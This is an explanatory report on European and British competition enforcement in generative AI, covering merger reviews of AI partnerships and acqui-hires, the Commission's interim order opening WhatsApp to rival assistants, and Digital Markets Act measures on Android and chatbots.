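ChatGPT's early success raised doubts about how much distribution matters, and the market shares add to them. Anthropic has also reached the top three without its own phone system or search engine, while Microsoft and Meta haven't, even though they can put an assistant in front of billions of people. Sensor Tower's figures may undercount use of assistants inside Word or WhatsApp, but distribution alone hasn't decided the market so far.

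Google's growth is harder to interpret because the company has its own inputs and its own routes to users. Under a deal with Apple, its models will also power the new version of Siri, the assistant on iPhones. Gemini's total of 900 million users doesn't separate people who sought it out from people who found it on a device they already owned, so it doesn't show whether Google is winning through quality or placement.

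The cost of running an agent also connects inputs and distribution. The French authority found that running an agent costs substantially more than training. A start-up that persuaded millions of people to switch would need much more compute to serve them, and it might have to rent that compute from the companies those people had switched from.

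## What competition enforcers can do

### The 2024 consultation

The European Commission began with a consultation on generative AI in early 2024. It asked which components a company needs to build and distribute an AI system, what keeps newcomers out, and how competition law might deal with any harm. Most contributions came from companies and business associations.

The replies mostly matched the interests of the people who sent them. CCIA Europe, the European branch of the technology trade association, described a dynamic market with many new entrants, though even it drew attention to some partnerships. News Media Europe (2024), whose members are publishers with content to license, saw "a tipping market". The AI Now Institute's *Joint Submission to the European Commission’s Consultation on Competition and Generative AI*, from civil society groups, described power in the sector as already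 highly concentrated.

The Commission held a workshop on 28 June, the day the French authority issued its first opinion on the sector. Vandenborre's *European Commission Workshop on Competition in Generative AI* (2024) lists Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, and Benoît Cœuré, the French authority's president, among the speakers. In July, Vestager and the heads of the British and American authorities published a *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024) to signal that they were ready to act.

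Three European Commission officials followed with a policy brief on 19 September. They found much the same barriers as the French authority: data, chips, cloud capacity and skilled staff. They were less sure that user feedback would protect the leading models as it had protected the leaders in some older digital markets.

The officials named five risks. A large company might keep key inputs from its rivals, or use its power over models to favour its own applications. Competitors might make agreements that weaken the rivalry between them. A company might also buy a young competitor to get rid of it, which lawyers call a killer acquisition. The fifth risk is a margin squeeze. Suppose a cloud provider charges a rival €9 for the computing behind each chatbot subscription and sells its own chatbot for €10. The rival can still buy the computing, but if it matches that price, it has only €1 per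 subscription left to pay for everything else.

The brief has no legal force. According to a disclaimer on its first page, the three officials are responsible for its contents, which don't necessarily reflect the Commission's position. The brief is still a useful guide to how the Commission might build a case. For example, many models earned little at the time, so the officials suggested measuring market shares by users, tokens processed or downloads instead of revenue. Measured by downloads, an open-weight model that earns its developer nothing could look like a market leader.

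### Geradin's views on enforcement

There is no known contribution to the consultation from Geradin or his firm, and his documented views on enforcement are about platforms.

Geradin complained at Fordham about cases that end too late to help, and he has criticized Apple for keeping its old app store practices under a new rule. Remedies in AI could fail in either way, although Geradin hasn't made that argument himself.

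### Merger control

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI escaped review because neither the Commission nor the British authority could identify a reviewable change of control. The Commission examined the partnership even though the companies never formally notified it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days, and Microsoft then got a non-voting observer seat on the board. The Commission preliminarily concluded that even after this Microsoft did not control OpenAI on a lasting basis. When the two companies renegotiated their relationship in 2025, Olivier Guersent, the Commission's top competition official, promised to check whether the new terms needed EU approval, as Comte and Hirst (2025) reported in *Microsoft-OpenAI talks being monitored by EU merger watchdog*.

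The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives a company only "material influence" over another's policy, as well as a later move from influence to control. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control* (2025), the CMA suspected such a move because Microsoft might have played an important part in Sam Altman's return to OpenAI. It decided that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019 but had not gained control. The inquiry took 15 months, and the CMA found that it had no jurisdiction, according to Macfarlanes' *Open and shut*. This was the last of five British merger inquiries into AI partnerships, and the law firm Weil noted that the CMA then faced new legal limits on its "unusually broad" powers.

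Both authorities found that merger law didn't cover the partnership, but neither found that it was harmless. Influence that builds up over several years through computing contracts and investment rounds may never produce the single change of control that merger rules require. The Commission can still examine the terms of such a partnership under its other competition rules, and exclusivity is the term most likely to raise competition concerns. In a 2024 speech republished by IEU Monitoring, the Commission described AI partnerships as pro-competitive in principle but warned that exclusive rights could entrench a company's position.

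An acqui-hire, in which a company takes over a start-up's key staff instead of buying it, can also escape EU merger review because the start-up's sales are too small. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including its chief executive, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. The Commission regarded this as a merger in law, because Microsoft had acquired everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in models and chatbots. But Inflection's sales were below the level for EU review, so several member states asked the Commission to take the case, which was a recognised solution at the time. On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in *Illumina* that a national authority cannot refer a deal that it has no power to review itself. The states withdrew their requests, and the Commission acknowledged this on 18 September, one day before it published the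 policy brief. The CMA had jurisdiction over the deal and cleared it.

Sales are a poor measure of a young AI company's importance. Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, about 86 times the site's annual revenue of $150 million. EU merger review normally requires at least two of the companies to have EU sales above €250 million each (Bologa, 2026, *AI Antitrust*), so the deal falls outside the usual rules. Ten civil society organisations have asked European authorities to investigate it, and the US Department of Justice is making inquiries.

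Some member states let their authorities call in smaller deals, which they can then refer to the Commission. Italy did this with Nvidia's purchase of the start-up Run:ai, and Nvidia challenged the Commission's right to review it. The EU courts are due to rule in December 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission will find it harder to review other small but important purchases this way, possibly including Hugging Face.

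### Abuse of dominance

Article 102 applies to conduct as well as deals, but only if the company is dominant in some market, which need not be AI. A company with a dominant search engine or messaging service can break the law by using that service to hold back rival AI products, so the Commission can bring a case without first deciding whether the model market has tipped.

Such a case could involve tying, self-preferencing or refusing rivals access to something they need to compete. Tying means making customers who want one product take another with it, for instance by building a chatbot into a search engine so that nobody can have the search engine alone. Self-preferencing means treating one's own product better than rivals' products, as when a cloud marketplace displays its owner's model above the others.

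Tying is probably the hardest to judge in AI. The Commission would have to show that there are two separate products, and an AI summary at the top of a results page could be a second product or simply an improvement to the search engine. Users may also like having the two together. Davies argued in *Innovation or Infringement* (2025) that dominant platforms can add generative AI lawfully, for example by letting competing AI services work with the platform. That would keep most of the convenience while giving users a choice.

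The Commission's case against Meta is about rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp. Meta used to let AI assistants reach people through WhatsApp's business tool, on the same basis as travel agents and other companies. ChatGPT used it, as did smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke. In October 2025 Meta announced a ban on rival general-purpose assistants, and from 15 January 2026 only its own Meta AI remained. Meta let rivals back in on 4 March but charged them a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent to the ban in practice.

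Meta argues that WhatsApp doesn't matter much to its rivals. A spokesperson told SiliconANGLE (2026) that people had other ways to reach AI assistants and that the Commission was wrong to treat the tool as a key distribution channel. Meta has a point, since ChatGPT became the largest assistant without depending on WhatsApp. But a small assistant without a well-known app may depend on it far more.

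Under older case law, a dominant company usually had to share its property only if rivals could not do business without it. In a 2025 judgment on Google's Android Auto, the Court of Justice relaxed this condition for platforms that a company has built for others to use. The European Commission (2026) accordingly described the WhatsApp tool as infrastructure that Meta had developed for third parties and previously opened to them. This argument would be weaker against a company that had always kept a service to itself.

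The Commission's June 2026 order restoring free access is provisional. Its legal basis is Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003, which allows measures before an investigation ends, according to Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the order can last up to three years and that, in the full text published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's claim that technical pressures justified the ban. The Commission had not reached a final decision on whether Meta broke the law.

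The order came about five months after the ban took effect, whereas the Commission spent more than six years on its case over Google's shopping service, a delay that supports Geradin's complaint about platform enforcement. But five months without WhatsApp is still a long time for a start-up that found most of its users there.

A second investigation, which the Commission formally opened on 9 December 2025, concerns whether Google broke competition rules by using web publishers' content, and videos uploaded to YouTube, for AI. The European Publishers Council followed with a complaint about AI Overviews and AI Mode, which answer questions inside Google Search. If Google's answer satisfies the reader, the publisher whose article supplied it loses a visit. Publishers also need Google's search traffic, so they have little power to bargain over how Google uses their work.

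### The Digital Markets Act

The DMA and Article 102 can apply to the same conduct, for instance when a gatekeeper adds an AI feature to its search engine. The DMA High-Level Group (2026), which brings together European regulators, named AI integration as an area where the two laws overlap and the authorities need to coordinate.

The European Commission reads the DMA as covering AI built into a designated service. On that reading, Google's duty not to rank its own services above rivals' in Search also applies to the AI features there. In July 2026 the Commission found that Google was breaking the ranking rule for services such as shopping and flights (*Case DMA.100193*, 2026). The decision came 28 months after the duty took effect, so rules set in advance can also be slow to work.

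So far, the DMA has affected AI most directly on Android phones. The European Commission found that only Gemini could use some functions, such as ordering a meal inside a delivery app. On 16 July 2026, the Commission ordered Google to give rival assistants access to functions like these, as PhoneArena's *The EU just forced Google’s hand on yet another Android feature* reported.

The final order gives Google more discretion than the April draft did. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), it covers twelve of the thirteen features in the draft, but rivals can use five of them only if they are certified under a scheme that Google runs. There is a reasonable case for checks, because an assistant that can read the screen and act inside a banking app could do serious damage. But Google will decide which of its competitors qualify, and a slow or fussy process could keep them out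 almost as well as a ban.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) might need a new category of core platform service to cover stand-alone chatbots. WilmerHale's *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act* (2025) explains that the Commission could propose adding AI to the list of core platform services after a market investigation, but the EU's legislature would have to agree. The academic paper *Integration of Generative AI in the Digital Markets Act* favours a separate category and argues that the DMA can protect competition in AI only to a limited extent without one.

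A quicker way may be to treat AI agents as "virtual assistants", which are already on the list. Legislators had voice assistants in mind, but *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?* concludes that the category could plausibly include AI agents. One difficulty is that a gatekeeper must have many business users as well as consumers. It isn't obvious whether a shop becomes a business user of ChatGPT when ChatGPT recommends its products. A company such as Booking.com, which offers its service inside ChatGPT, is more clearly a business user.

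The Commission published its first review of the DMA in April 2026 and left the list of services unchanged. Many of those it consulted wanted the law to cover more of AI and cloud computing, but the Commission chose to concentrate on enforcing the existing rules, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU’s First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, complained that the Commission recognised AI as needing "particular focus" but committed to no concrete measures. It wanted the Commission to designate the dominant AI assistants at once under the virtual assistant category. It welcomed plans to designate several large cloud providers but thought the DMA's duties would need adapting to suit them.

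CCIA argued the opposite in June 2026. In *Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous ‘Taxonomy Trap’*, Peters (2026) presented a study for the association that recommended relying on existing competition law instead. CCIA's opposition is unsurprising, since its members include companies that the DMA already regulates. But the objection about categories still deserves an answer, because ChatGPT can search the web, write software and host other companies' services, and duties designed for one of these functions may make little sense for the others.

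The objection is weaker against regulating these products as virtual assistants, because the Commission would then be regulating a function that many of them now share. It is also weaker for features such as access to a phone's screen, where the Commission can specify what rivals need without deciding what kind of product AI is. Relying only on competition law would mean proving dominance and abuse each time. The Meta case moved quickly, but partly because Meta had closed a service that was previously open.

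The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act in August 2026. That law requires OpenAI to assess and reduce risks from illegal content and other risks to the public, such as threats to elections or to children. It does not make ChatGPT a gatekeeper or oblige OpenAI to treat competitors fairly.

### Acting early or late

The argument for acting early is that once a market has tipped toward one company, the shift is hard to reverse. Bruegel argues that Google is repeating on Android the approach it used to win the search market. AI assistants, like search engines, improve with use, and most people carry only one phone. If Google's assistant gets far enough ahead because rivals can't work properly on Android, opening the system later may not bring users back.

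Others doubt that regulators can know what to regulate. ICLE, a research centre sceptical of regulation, points out in *The DMA's AI Dilemma* that the DMA did not anticipate AI's rapid rise and may become outdated sooner than expected. The lawyers Gilbert and Tremolada, in *GenAI and Antitrust*, also advise authorities to be cautious while the technology is uncertain. Problems can ease quickly, as they did in the chip market. At the end of 2023 buyers waited nearly 12 months for Nvidia's H100, but by the time of the Commission's policy brief the wait was three to four months. A rule to ration chips could have arrived after the worst of the shortage. However, Nvidia remained dominant, so the shorter wait was weak evidence of healthy competition.

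A simple calculation shows why people who agree on the evidence can still disagree about timing. Let p be the probability that the market will tip without intervention, H the harm if it does, and C the cost of rules that turn out to be unnecessary. If early action would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H)

If the harm from tipping (H) is 100 and the harm from unnecessary rules (C) is 20, both invented values, an authority should act once it thinks tipping is more than about 17% likely. If the two harms are equal, the threshold rises to 50%. Waiting makes more sense if better evidence will arrive before the market tips, but less if that evidence will be rivals closing down.

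The harm a mistake does also depends on the remedy. The order against Meta is temporary and mostly restores terms that Meta used to offer, so the Commission can lift it without much lasting damage if its case fails. Designating every large AI assistant as a gatekeeper would be a bigger commitment. The Android order falls between the two, since Google must build and maintain new connections for its rivals.

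An authority can also correctly see that a market is tipping but misjudge who will win it. The Android order protects rivals from Google, but one of the companies best placed to use the new access is OpenAI, already a market leader. That access could bring a small assistant its first customers, or it could make OpenAI's ChatGPT hard to displace.
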